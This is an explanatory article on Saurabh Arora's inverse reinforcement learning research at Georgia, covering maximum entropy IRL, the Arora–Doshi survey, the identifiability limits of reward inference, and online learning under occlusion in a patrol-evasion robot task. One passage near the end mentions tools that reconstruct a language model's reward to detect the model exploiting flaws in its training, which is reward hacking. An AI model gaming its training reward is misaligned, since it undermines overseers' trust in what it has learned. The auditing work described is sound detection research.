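# Saurabh Arora and inverse reinforcement learning research at the University of Georgia

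## Who is Saurabh Arora, and what is inverse reinforcement learning?

Saurabh Arora is a robotics and machine learning researcher who earned a doctorate at the University of Georgia in 2023 for work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and here it represents the agent's preferences. For example, a robot might watch a person sort onions, infer which outcomes the person wants, and then sort onions itself. Arora's research dealt with robots that have imperfect data about such a demonstration. The data may arrive in pieces, have parts missing, mix several ways of doing the task, or contain camera errors.

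### Education and publications

Arora earned a B.Tech. from the University of Delhi in 2008 and an M.S. from the University of Delaware in 2016. Arora completed a doctorate at the University of Georgia in August 2023 with the dissertation *Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Imperfect Observations*. Prashant Doshi, a professor of computing at Georgia, directed the dissertation, and the committee members were Bikramjit Banerjee, Khaled Rasheed, Frederick Maier and Scott Niekum.

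At the University of Delaware, Arora belonged to Herbert Tanner's robotics group. The group's alumni list, on the university's *Research team* page, describes Arora as a master's graduate whose last known affiliation is the University of Georgia. Arora's years at Delaware produced a conference paper with Tanner, *Programming by demonstration for Locally k-Testable tasks* (2016). A Delaware thesis on the same subject, *Attributes of programming by demonstration of a task* (2016), is very probably Arora's.

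In programming by demonstration, an expert gives a machine examples of a task instead of writing code for it. The Delaware thesis treats a task as a formal language. Each acceptable way of doing the task is a string of symbols, and blocks of k neighbouring symbols are enough to tell whether a string belongs to the language. A machine that has learned two such tasks can combine them with "and", "or" and "not" without further training. The thesis tested the method on an agent crossing a grid while avoiding forbidden moves, and on a mobile robot arm putting objects of two colours on matching shelves. On the grid, the learner found every permitted way of finishing, while IRL, the comparison method, had trouble doing so without more demonstrations. The method's computing time grows exponentially with the number of symbols, and the kind of task has to be specified beforehand. If the thesis is indeed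 Arora's, it used IRL as a comparison before IRL became the main subject of Arora's research.

The bibliography database entry *Saurabh Arora* includes five refereed publications on IRL from the Georgia years:

- 2019: *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion*, at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents
- 2021: *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning: Challenges, methods and progress*, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*
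- 2021: *I2RL: online inverse reinforcement learning under occlusion*, in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*
- 2021: *Min-Max Entropy Inverse RL of Multiple Tasks*, at the robotics conference ICRA
- 2022: *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model*, at the Conference on Robot Learning

The public record found for Arora ends with the 2023 degree.

### The lab, the collaborators and the grant

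Arora did the Georgia research in Doshi's THINC lab, whose members work on multiagent systems, reinforcement learning, mobile robots and the semantic web, according to Wevolver's *THINC Lab* profile. Doshi's background is in decision-making under uncertainty. Doshi and Piotr Gmytrasiewicz developed a framework in which an agent models what other agents believe and intend, according to the University of Georgia's *Prashant Doshi* profile. The goal of the robotics work is for robots to learn a task just by watching someone do it. Doshi has since co-founded InversAI, a company that is testing onion-sorting robots in Georgia's packing sheds.

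Kenneth Bogert, a graduate of the lab who moved to the University of North Carolina at Asheville, had already worked with Doshi on IRL under occlusion, where part of the expert's trajectory is hidden from the learner. Their first method counted only the states the learner could see. A later one averaged over the possible ways of filling in the hidden part, and Arora's online method builds directly on that. Bogert's technique for estimating how actions change the world also inspired Arora's later method for estimating a camera's errors. Banerjee, at the University of Southern Mississippi, co-wrote *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) with Arora and Doshi. It is hard to say who had which idea, since Arora speaks of contributions "from my team" and thanks Doshi, Banerjee and Bogert for help with both the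 research and the writing.

A National Science Foundation grant covered many of the same topics. Award IIS-1830421 was for robust inverse learning in human-robot collaboration, and the poster *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion* (2021), by Doshi, Hong and Bogert, dates it to 18 August 2018. Yi Hong, also at Georgia, was a third investigator. *Inverse Learning of Robot Behavior for Collaborative Planning*, by the same three, lists three tasks planned for 2018 to 2021: handling hidden parts of a demonstration, handling noisy observations, and having robots collaborate with people on the spot. Arora's papers fit under the first two.

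The investigators also presented Arora's methods as results of the project. Two posters by Doshi, Hong and Bogert, *Toward Autonomous LfO using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and *NRI* (2021), include both online IRL and multi-task IRL. The posters name only the investigators, so they link the grant to the methods but don't show how much of Arora's own position it paid for.

### States, policies and rewards

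In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a program starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and the program searches for behaviour that earns a high reward.

Arora gives several reasons for learning a reward function from an expert's behavior. Few people have the skill to write good reward values by hand for a real job. A reward function also carries over to new situations better than a copied list of moves, because it records what the moves were for. A learner can then act on the reward function or use it to predict what the expert will do next. Researchers have used IRL to fly helicopters, steer robots politely through crowds and predict taxi routes.

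The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. In the onion-sorting task of Arora and colleagues, a state records where the onion is, where the gripper is, whether the onion looks blemished, and whether the sorter has judged several onions at once. Actions move the sorter from one state to another, and the transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for a given current state and action. The discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

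A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent following it can expect, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a set of trajectories. Standard IRL gives the learner the demonstration and the whole MDP except the rewards, and assumes that the expert behaves optimally. These assumptions are generous, because a real robot has to be given or learn its transition probabilities, and people who sort onions for hours make mistakes.

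A learner could try to find a separate reward for every state and action, but there may be thousands. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed something more economical in 2004, and Arora's main methods follow them. The reward becomes a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

Each feature φ is 1 if some condition holds and 0 otherwise, and its weight θ measures how much that condition matters. Suppose φ₁ is 1 when the sorter bins a blemished onion and φ₂ is 1 when the sorter bins a good one. A careful sorter might have weights of 1 and −1. The learner knows the features in advance and only has to find the weights.

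To find them, the learner compares feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature that a behaviour produces. For example, suppose each step is one onion and γ is 0.9. If the expert bins blemished onions at steps 0 and 2 of one trajectory, the total for the first feature is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. If the expert bins one at step 1 of a second trajectory, the total is 0.9, and the feature expectation is the average of the two, 1.355. If the expert never bins a good onion, the second feature expectation is 0.

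Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. With weights of 1 and −1, the expert's value is 1.355. A learner that matches all of the expert's feature expectations therefore does as well as the expert under any weights, including the true ones, which it doesn't know. This holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If the sorter also cares about not bruising the onions and no feature records bruising, a learner could match every feature expectation and still bruise the onions.

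### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Matching an expert's behaviour is easier than finding out what the expert wants. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a value of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. A zero reward therefore meets the requirement that the expert's behaviour be optimal, but it is useless because it fits any other behaviour equally well.

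Many less silly reward functions also fit the same behaviour. Doubling all the weights, for example, doesn't change the best policy. Or suppose every blemished onion in the shed has a dark spot. Rewarding a sorter for binning blemished onions then produces the same behaviour as rewarding it for binning spotted ones, and more footage of the same shed would not show which reward is correct. The behaviour would differ only if a load of spotted but sound onions arrived. Arora and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions fit any given behaviour.

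So an IRL method needs another principle for choosing among the rewards that fit. In the first formal treatment, Ng and Stuart Russell chose the reward that makes the expert's policy outperform the next best policy by the widest margin. This rules out a zero reward, under which all policies do equally well. But the demonstration gives no evidence that the expert's true reward produces a wide margin, and Arora and colleagues object that choosing by margin introduces a bias. Bayesian methods instead assign each candidate reward a prior probability and update it using the demonstrations, so the result depends partly on the choice of prior.

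### Maximum entropy IRL

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed another principle, maximum entropy, which most of Arora's methods extend. Many probability distributions over trajectories match the expert's feature expectations, and maximum entropy IRL picks the one that adds no assumptions beyond that match.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If P(X) is the probability of trajectory X, the method maximises −Σ P(X) log P(X) under two conditions. The probabilities must sum to 1, and the average of each feature under P must equal the expert's feature expectation. The standard way of solving such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each condition and set the derivative for each P(X) to zero. Write f(X) for the discounted feature totals of X, θ for the multipliers on the feature conditions and η for the one on the sum. Then

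−log P(X) − 1 + η + θ·f(X) = 0, and so P(X) = exp(θ·f(X)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f(X)) over all trajectories. The multipliers θ are the reward weights, and θ·f(X) is the total reward of the trajectory. Each extra unit of reward therefore makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. (This simple form is for tasks in which actions have certain outcomes. Where chance enters, the transition probabilities have to enter the formula as well.)

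Suppose a task has only two possible trajectories, A with a total reward of 1 and B with a total reward of 0. The exponentials are e¹ ≈ 2.718 and e⁰ = 1, and their sum, Z, is about 3.718. A therefore has a probability of 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73, and B has a probability of about 0.27. The expert usually takes A but sometimes takes B, so the model allows for human mistakes that strict optimality would rule out.

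IRL does the same calculation in reverse. Suppose there is one feature, worth 1 on A and 0 on B, and the expert takes A in 73 of 100 demonstrations, so the expert's feature expectation is 0.73. The learner starts with a weight of 0, which makes A and B equally likely and gives a predicted expectation of 0.5. The prediction is 0.23 too low, so the learner adds this gap to the weight. That raises the probability of A to about 0.56 and shrinks the gap to about 0.17. Repeated steps bring the weight to ln(0.73/0.27), or 0.99, which is close to the reward of 1 in the forward example. If the expert always took A, no finite weight would match exactly, and the weight would keep growing for as long as the learner ran.

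Some of the earlier ambiguity goes away. A zero reward now predicts a 50–50 split, which does not fit the 73–27 split. The scale of the reward also matters, since totals of 10 and 0 would make A almost certain. But adding 5 to both totals still changes nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between them. The method also does not separate blemishes from dark spots, because when two features always occur together, only the sum of their weights has any effect.

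Calculating Z takes the most computation. With four actions available at each step, there are more than a trillion action sequences of length twenty. Some researchers instead define the distribution over policies. The set of policies is also very large, but it does not grow with the length of the trajectory.

Errors in the feature expectations also distort the learned weight. Suppose the learner's camera records 10 of the expert's 73 A trajectories as B. The feature expectation drops to 0.63 and the learned weight from 0.99 to 0.53, so the learner underestimates how much the expert cares about the feature by almost half.

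## What did Arora and Doshi's survey of the field find?

In *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Arora and Doshi found that researchers had made good progress on the ambiguity of IRL, but that most methods still worked only on toy problems. The second finding is out of date, since researchers have since applied IRL to more than a hundred million real trips and to language models.

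Arora and Doshi submitted the article in October 2017, released a preprint in June 2018 and published the final version in March 2021. It has 102 references, none of them to a paper by Arora.

### A problem first, methods second

"IRL" can mean the problem or the algorithms that try to solve it, and Arora and Doshi organise their survey around the problem. They define it, list the difficulties that every method faces, describe the methods, and go back through the difficulties to show which methods help with each. An engineer whose main trouble is noisy data, for example, can look up the methods that deal with it. Arora and Doshi also expect successful systems to combine several methods, because real tasks tend to have several difficulties.

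Their running example is a car joining a busy motorway. A designer could write a reward by hand, with +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the nearest car in the lane and −1 for an action that does the opposite. But this reward ignores distance, so a car could match speeds while driving just in front of another car's bumper. With IRL, a learner would use recordings of real merges to infer how drivers weigh speed against safety.

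### Four challenges

The first challenge is accurate inference. IRL is ambiguous, and it is also hard to measure how close a learned reward is to the true one. Comparing reward values directly doesn't work, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Comparing policies can also mislead. A learned driving policy could match the expert's in 99 of 100 states, giving it a learned behaviour accuracy of 99%, and still crash the car because it accelerates at the end of the ramp where the expert brakes.

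Another measure, inverse learning error, is the value lost under the true reward by following the learned policy. It would reflect the crash, but researchers can calculate it only in tests where they already know the true reward. In the 2018 preprint of *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi concluded that this was the error to measure. By 2021 they had decided that no single metric was enough.

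Generalisation is difficult because demonstrations usually cover a small part of the state space. A learner trained only on drivers merging in light traffic still needs sensible rewards for a traffic jam. Researchers can test generalisation by holding back some of the trajectories. When a learner generalises well, its designer is also tempted to collect fewer demonstrations, which makes the estimate less accurate.

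IRL is also sensitive to prior knowledge. The designer supplies the features and often the transition probabilities, and mistakes in either distort the learned reward. In off-road navigation work by Silver and colleagues, an expert took a detour that no planner using the given features would choose. A method that assumes the expert is optimal fits the detour by underestimating the difficulty of crossing the grass along the way, and that error affects its choice of route elsewhere.

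Finally, the computation required grows much faster than the size of the problem. If the merging task records the position and speed of two cars, with ten levels for each, it has 10,000 states, and a third car raises the number to a million. Many IRL methods solve the whole MDP again every time they adjust the reward. Bigger problems also need more demonstrations to cover them.

### Four families of methods

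Most of the methods follow the same loop. The learner guesses a reward, solves the MDP to see what behaviour the reward would produce, compares this with the expert's behaviour, adjusts the reward and repeats. The families of methods differ mainly in what they optimise.

**Maximum margin** methods either widen the margin by which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives, as Ng and Russell did, or shrink the gap between the expert's feature expectations and the learner's. Syed and Schapire's version is a game in which the learner picks a policy and an adversary picks the weights that make that policy look worst. The number of demonstrations Abbeel and Ng's version needs depends on the number of features, not on the size of the state space. Bias is a drawback of these methods, and some produce policies that give zero probability to actions the expert took.

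**Maximum entropy** methods avoid that bias and tolerate noisy demonstrations. They also work better with many features. Their bound on the error in feature expectations grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the bound for several margin methods grows linearly.

**Bayesian** methods keep a probability for every candidate reward. Suppose one candidate makes braking worth 1 more than accelerating, another makes accelerating worth 1 more, and the likelihood of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Braking then has a probability of 0.73 under the first candidate and 0.27 under the second. If the two candidates start out equally likely, seeing the driver brake once raises the first candidate's probability to 0.73, and seeing three brakings raises it to 0.95. The learner can then request more demonstrations from the expert in the states where uncertainty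 is greatest. This reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but it takes more computation and interrupts the expert.

**Classification and regression** methods treat each state as an item to label and the expert's action as the correct label. The learner looks for reward weights that give the expert's action the highest score. Some of these methods reduce computation by avoiding solving the MDP repeatedly. Others build complex features from simple ones, so they depend less on the designer's choice of features. But a plain classifier assumes every label is correct, so it learns the wrong behavior from poor demonstrations. Brown and colleagues addressed this by adding a ranking of the demonstrations by quality, and their learner outperformed the demonstrator in simulated tasks.

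Arora and Doshi count two milestones: the methods' collective success in reducing ambiguity, and the widespread use of rewards that are weighted sums of features, which greatly narrows the search. The methods reduce ambiguity by choosing one reward, or a distribution over rewards, according to a stated principle, but this does not show that the choice is what the expert wants.

### Extensions and open questions

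In the basic problem, the learner sees everything, the expert has one reward function, and the designer knows the features and transition probabilities. Arora and Doshi review work that drops each of these assumptions. A robot watching someone pick fruit, for example, can't see how hard the person squeezes, so Bogert and colleagues averaged over the possible forces. Drivers behave differently before, during and after a merge, so a learner may have to sort trajectories into groups and find a reward function for each, sometimes without knowing how many groups there are.

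Bogert and Doshi estimated unknown transition probabilities by breaking a robot's movements down into the turning of its wheels, which many movements share. Other researchers replaced the weighted sum with a neural network or another nonlinear function, which can represent more complicated preferences but needs more data and can overfit.

Arora and Doshi's harshest criticism is that existing methods "do not scale reasonably to beyond a few dozens of states" or to more than ten actions. This was too harsh even in 2021, since the same article mentions a maximum entropy result on a problem with thousands of states and actions, though that result relied on approximations and deterministic actions. They also complain that few researchers had proved how much data or time their methods need, and that the field had no standard set of test problems. Their open questions include when to learn a reward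 directly and when to match the expert's policy, how to learn from several experts who interact, and what to do when preferences change over time.

### Preferences and mistakes in the survey

Arora and Doshi describe IRL as inferring "the hidden preferences of another agent from its observed behavior". They treat a reward function as a compact representation of those preferences, in which each feature stands for one thing the expert cares about. They assume this without arguing for it, but they warn that the learned reward may not be the true one.

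The survey discusses human error only as imperfect demonstrations, meaning suboptimal actions, routes that are too long and attempts that fail. The remedies are to leave some slack in the optimisation or to model the expert as partly random. Arora and Doshi do not discuss systematic biases, such as overconfidence or impatience, that push people's choices in one direction. They also do not discuss AI safety or value alignment, so the survey does not show Arora's views on either.

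### The objection from human irrationality

Systematic mistakes are a deeper problem than noise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that the same actions fit many combinations of goals and mistakes, and that no amount of observation can show which combination is correct.

They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. If the person's policy is π, then any pair with p(R) = π explains the behaviour. For example, a sorter who bins every blemished onion and keeps every good one might want the blemished onions gone and plan well. The sorter might instead want to keep the blemished onions but always choose the worst possible action for that goal, or might want nothing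 and bin onions out of habit. Every reward function fits the behaviour, because for each one there is a planner that turns it into π.

This is worse than the usual ambiguity of IRL. Watching the person handle a load of spotted but sound onions can show whether blemishes or dark spots matter to them, but the three explanations above predict the same choices for that load and every other. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the person's whole policy, so there is nothing left to observe. They also use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine then does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

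Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the sorter who wants the opposite and always fails, even though that story sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of planner p and reward R, and reversing both adds only two minus signs. If the negative planner is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the original policy. Explaining the sorter as acting from habit takes little more than a description of the policy, which is about as short as any explanation can be.

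A realistic account has to include every bias and its strength. It would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations. They conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, and their whole argument assumes a programming language in which operations like negation are short.

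### Replies to the objection

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough. For an onion sorter, it may be enough to assume that workers mostly do what they are paid to do. Such an assumption is much harder to find for someone's choices about health or money.

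IRL usually assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to take better actions. This assumption can lead to serious errors. For example, IRL would infer that someone who wants to get up early but usually oversleeps prefers to sleep. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on such errors. Skalse and Abate proved that assuming noisy rationality leads to the right optimal policies only if the person takes the best action most often. Hong and colleagues showed that, when actions are continuous, a tiny error in the model of behaviour can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

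Schwarzer and colleagues, who include Scott Niekum of Arora's doctoral committee, propose learning the link between behaviour and reward from examples of behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known. One neural network summarises the behaviour on a task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. The method came close to the maximum score on an existing benchmark of suboptimal behaviour. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the poor demonstrations allowed. It replaces a theory of how people plan with the assumption that new people go wrong in the same ways as the people in the training data. Someone still has to supply the known rewards, so the method does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann.

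Researchers can also fix the goal and infer the mistakes. In their review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the economists Rawat and Rust (2026) give the example of professional tennis. Researchers can safely assume that a server wants to win, so the choice of serves is evidence of the server's beliefs about their chances. Anderson and colleagues used this approach and attributed poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs. Such clear goals are rare, and Rawat and Rust still find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

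### What behaviour can identify

Even if the expert is rational in the way the model assumes, behaviour does not fully determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact limit. When the transition probabilities and discount factor are known, behaviour in one environment identifies the reward only up to a "potential", an arbitrary number attached to each state, and more data from the same environment does not remove this ambiguity.

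For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 10 when the sorter is holding an onion and 0 otherwise. The altered reward adds 9 for picking up an onion and subtracts 10 for the next action, which puts it down. Discounted by one step, the 10 counts as 9, so the two changes cancel and the best policy stays the same. If the onions are wet and half of the attempts to pick one up fail, the altered reward still adds 9 for every attempt but subtracts 10 only after the half that succeed. The robot would then gain 4.5 on average from each attempt, so it might keep trying to pick up onions and putting them back down.

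One of Arora and Doshi's main arguments for IRL is that a change in the environment's noise can ruin a learned policy but leaves the reward function usable. This is true of the expert's real reward, but a learned reward may fail even if it fits the original data equally well. The survey mentions one method, adversarial IRL, that tries to separate the reward from the environment. Rawat and Rust note that its guarantee holds only if each action's outcome is certain and the reward depends only on the state.

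According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved that observing the expert in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities can identify the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes the expert is rational, so it does not address Armstrong and Mindermann's objection.

Other recent work has a weaker goal than recovering the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks a reward that preserves how one player responds to another, and shows that in some cases even this cannot be found. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also treats the agent's model of the world as uncertain, and examines which actions remain possible in a new situation.

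Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which researchers fitted a model to the control group and accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. This is good evidence that the inferred reward is useful for prediction, but it can't show that the reward is what people want, because a model with both the goals and the competence reversed makes exactly the same predictions.

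### Scale and language models

Rawat and Rust refer readers to four comprehensive surveys of IRL, including Arora and Doshi's. However, the survey's conclusion about scale no longer holds. In 2024, Barnes and colleagues used IRL to learn route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, with a reward model of 360 million parameters. Their recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published real-world use of IRL.

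Arora and Doshi had suggested trying general search techniques such as the firefly algorithm, but much of the progress came from neural networks and from sampling trajectories. Guided cost learning, for example, improves the policy for only a few steps after each change to the reward, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem every time. Arora and Doshi's complaint about missing proofs is also somewhat less true now, because Kang and colleagues proved in 2025 that their method converges under stated conditions, even when the transition probabilities are unknown.

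Language models involve even larger problems. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A model typically chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, compared with the ten actions in the survey's criticism. However, estimating transition probabilities, one of the challenges in the survey, is almost unnecessary because adding a token to a text has only one possible result.

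Developers usually teach a language model from demonstrations by having it copy them token by token. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, with this method, a small error takes the model into a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes further errors. The bound on the total loss grows with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long can have a hundred times the loss. In the IRL alternative, developers train a reward model to tell the expert's answers from the language model's, and train the language model to produce answers that score well. They alternate between the two, much as in the loop that Arora and Doshi describe.

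Several groups have used this idea to teach reasoning. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic learns to distinguish expert answers from the model's, so training does not need a program to check the answers. *rePIRL* (2026) learns rewards for each step of a solution and needs special techniques to make IRL work at this size.

Hand-picked features are also still in use. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learn a reward from a small set of features of each response, which keeps the reward readable. The method improved models whether or not they had already learned by copying demonstrations, and a single model could adapt its answers to different audiences.

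Other researchers use IRL to infer a trained language model's goals, treating the model as the expert. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward from the model's behaviour and searches it for signs that the model has learned to exploit flaws in its training. As elsewhere in IRL, many rewards could explain the same answers, so *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses a Bayesian method that keeps a distribution over possible rewards and narrows it in stages.

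## How can a robot learn preferences from observations that arrive gradually and are partly hidden?

In incremental inverse reinforcement learning (I2RL), a robot revises its estimate of the expert's reward function whenever new observations arrive, and it uses the current estimate to guess what the expert did out of sight. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee presented the idea in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion* (2019). Their 2021 paper, *I2RL*, added full proofs and a test in a larger building layout. In their experiments, I2RL learned about as accurately as a method that processes all the data at once, but up to four times as fast.

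In the task that motivated this work, a robot watches other robots patrol a building and then has to reach a goal without any of them seeing it. It watches from a fixed spot, so the patrollers spend much of their time out of view. Its time is also limited, and a batch method has to wait for all the data or start again each time more arrive, so the robot might miss its chance to move while it is still calculating.

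### Learning in sessions

I2RL divides the learning into sessions. Each session uses the expert's MDP without its rewards and the newest trajectories to revise the reward estimate from the previous session.

The learner does not store old trajectories. It keeps a summary of them: how many there have been, and their average feature expectations. This is enough because maximum entropy IRL uses a demonstration only through its feature expectations. If 20 old trajectories average 0.6 on some feature and 5 new ones average 0.8, the new average is

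(20 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8) / 25 = 0.64.

When the learner can see everything, using the summary gives the same answer as going back through all 25 trajectories. The summary takes up no more memory after a million trajectories than after 25.

A learner can stop when a new session barely changes the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the learned reward gives to the observed behaviour. The log-likelihood can level off or dip temporarily, so Arora recommends checking how much it varies over several iterations before stopping. Arora and colleagues also suggest stopping when the inverse learning error no longer falls, which a learner can check only in tests. In their experiments, the learner continued until the data ran out.

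The framework does not specify how a session turns data into a reward estimate, so it also covers earlier online methods. In one by Jin and colleagues, each session uses a single action, and the learner changes the reward when the expert does something it did not predict. DARKO, a program that forecasts the activities of a person wearing a camera, has a session each time the person reaches a goal. Neither method was designed for hidden data, and Jin's learner cannot update when an action is out of sight.

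### Filling in the hidden parts

Arora's method within the framework is latent maximum entropy I2RL, where "latent" means hidden. It adapts the batch method that Bogert, Doshi and others developed for occlusion. Each session repeats three steps.

The learner first samples possible versions of the hidden movements. Suppose a patroller goes round a corner and comes back a few seconds later. The learner uses its model of how patrollers move to rule out routes that would take too long. It treats the remaining routes as more probable if they have more reward under its current weights. If a turn at the near end of the hallway is three times as probable as a turn at the far end, the learner counts the hidden period as 0.75 of a near turn and 0.25 of a far one, ignoring discounting. It estimates these proportions from the samples because there are usually too many routes to list.

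Next, the learner adds the completed trajectories to its running average, as in the calculation above.

It then refits the reward weights. As in ordinary maximum entropy IRL, it uses the gap between the expert's feature expectations, here the running average, and those that its current weights predict. It estimates the predicted ones by simulating the best policy under those weights. Instead of adding the gap to the weight, the learner multiplies each weight by the exponential of its gap times a step size, and divides all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. For example, take two weights of 0.5, a gap of 0.2 on the first feature, no gap on the second, and a step size of 1. The first weight becomes 0.5 × 1.22 = 0.61, and after the division the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. (The published pseudocode has a minus sign in the exponent, which would move the weights the wrong way and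 is presumably a misprint.)

The new weights change which hidden routes seem probable, so the learner samples again and repeats the steps until the weights converge. This procedure is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for incomplete data. Wrong weights can make the wrong routes seem probable, and fitting the weights to those routes then reinforces the error. To address this, the batch method starts several times from random weights and keeps the solution with the highest entropy.

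The running average causes a further problem when data are hidden. The learner fills in the earliest trajectories when it has the least information about the expert, and it can't correct them later because it no longer has them. Suppose bad guesses made the average over the first 20 trajectories 0.6 instead of 0.7. This error alone makes the average 0.08 too low after 25 trajectories and 0.02 too low after 100. A batch method avoids the error by filling in every gap again whenever the weights change, but it takes much longer.

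### How many trajectories are enough?

Arora and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the learned weights can explain the data than the true weights do. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent measurements all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is more than ε away from the true mean is at most 2exp(−2nε²). With K features, the probability that at least one average is that far off is at most K times as large:

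δ = 2K exp(−2nε²), and so n = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

The feature totals can be larger than 1, so the proof first multiplies them by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor.

The patrol task has six features. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, n is ln(120)/0.02, or about 239 trajectories. The text of both the dissertation and the journal article gives ε as 0.05, but their tables and arithmetic are consistent only with 0.1. A value of 0.05 would require 957 trajectories.

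The hidden parts have their own tolerance, εₛ, and their own failure probability, δₛ. The same formula applies, with the number of random samples in place of n. Setting εₛ to 0.05 and δₛ to 0.1 requires 957 samples. Putting the two together, the probability is at least 1 − δ − δₛ, or 80%, that the loss in log-likelihood is no more than

4Kε̄ / (1 − γ), where ε̄ = (ε + εₛ)/2.

This holds only if the trajectories are independent, the learner knows the transition probabilities and features, and the refitting step finds the best weights. The true weights must also lie between 0 and 1. The experiments do not fully meet these conditions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the sessions may not be independent, because they are five-step pieces of a continuous patrol. The formula for the hidden parts accounts only for random sampling error. If the current weights are wrong, the learner samples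 from the wrong distribution, and more samples do not correct this.

Even if every condition held, the limit would be too loose to be useful here. The papers don't make the following comparison. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem permits a log-likelihood loss of 4 × 6 × 0.075 / 0.01 = 180 per trajectory. With 124 states and 4 actions, there are 496 possible state-action pairs at each step and 496⁵ possible five-step sequences. A learner that ignored the data and gave every sequence the same probability would have a log-likelihood of −5 ln 496, or about −31. Since no log-likelihood can be above 0, its loss could be at most 31, so it would still satisfy the guarantee. With equal tolerances for the visible and hidden parts, it would take more than 14,000 trajectories to bring the permitted loss down to 31.

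Much of the guarantee's looseness comes from dividing by 1 − γ, which allows for endless trajectories in which a feature could total as much as 100. In five steps the total can't exceed 4.9, and using 4.9 in the same formula reduces the permitted loss to about 8.8. A useful guarantee for short trajectories therefore looks possible. The published guarantee shows that the permitted error shrinks as data accumulate, but it gives no reason to think that 239 trajectories are enough.

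Arora and colleagues further prove that once the old trajectories greatly outnumber the new ones, the likelihood does not fall from one session to the next. They also prove that the learner's average loss over all sessions approaches zero if it tightens its tolerance over time, but this proof covers only the case where the learner can fully observe the expert.

However, the schedule they suggest tightens the tolerance too fast. The tolerance in session i is proportional to 1/i, while the total data from equal-sized sessions grows only in proportion to i. The formula for δ then eventually gives a failure probability above 1, so the theorem's confidence drops to zero. Shrinking the tolerance more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/i^(1/4), would avoid this.

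### Getting past the patrols

Bogert and Doshi had designed the patrol task for earlier work on occlusion. A patroller's state is its position and the direction it faces, and it can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. It can see up to three grid cells ahead. In the main layout, two robots patrol part of the fifth floor of a University of Georgia building. Their reward function has one feature for moving to a new cell and five for turning in different regions. The true weights are 0.57 for moving and 0.43 for turning in one of those regions, which makes the robots go back and forth.

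The learner has a different goal from the patrollers, so copying them would not help. It infers a reward function for each patroller, works out their policies, and predicts where they will be at each moment. It then plans a route to its goal and waits for a gap in the patrols.

Arora and colleagues measured learned behaviour accuracy, the share of states in which the learned policies pick the same actions as the patrollers' real ones. A good policy can still score badly on this measure, because several policies may work equally well for the same task. The researchers therefore also measured inverse learning error and the share of runs in which the learner reached the goal unseen.

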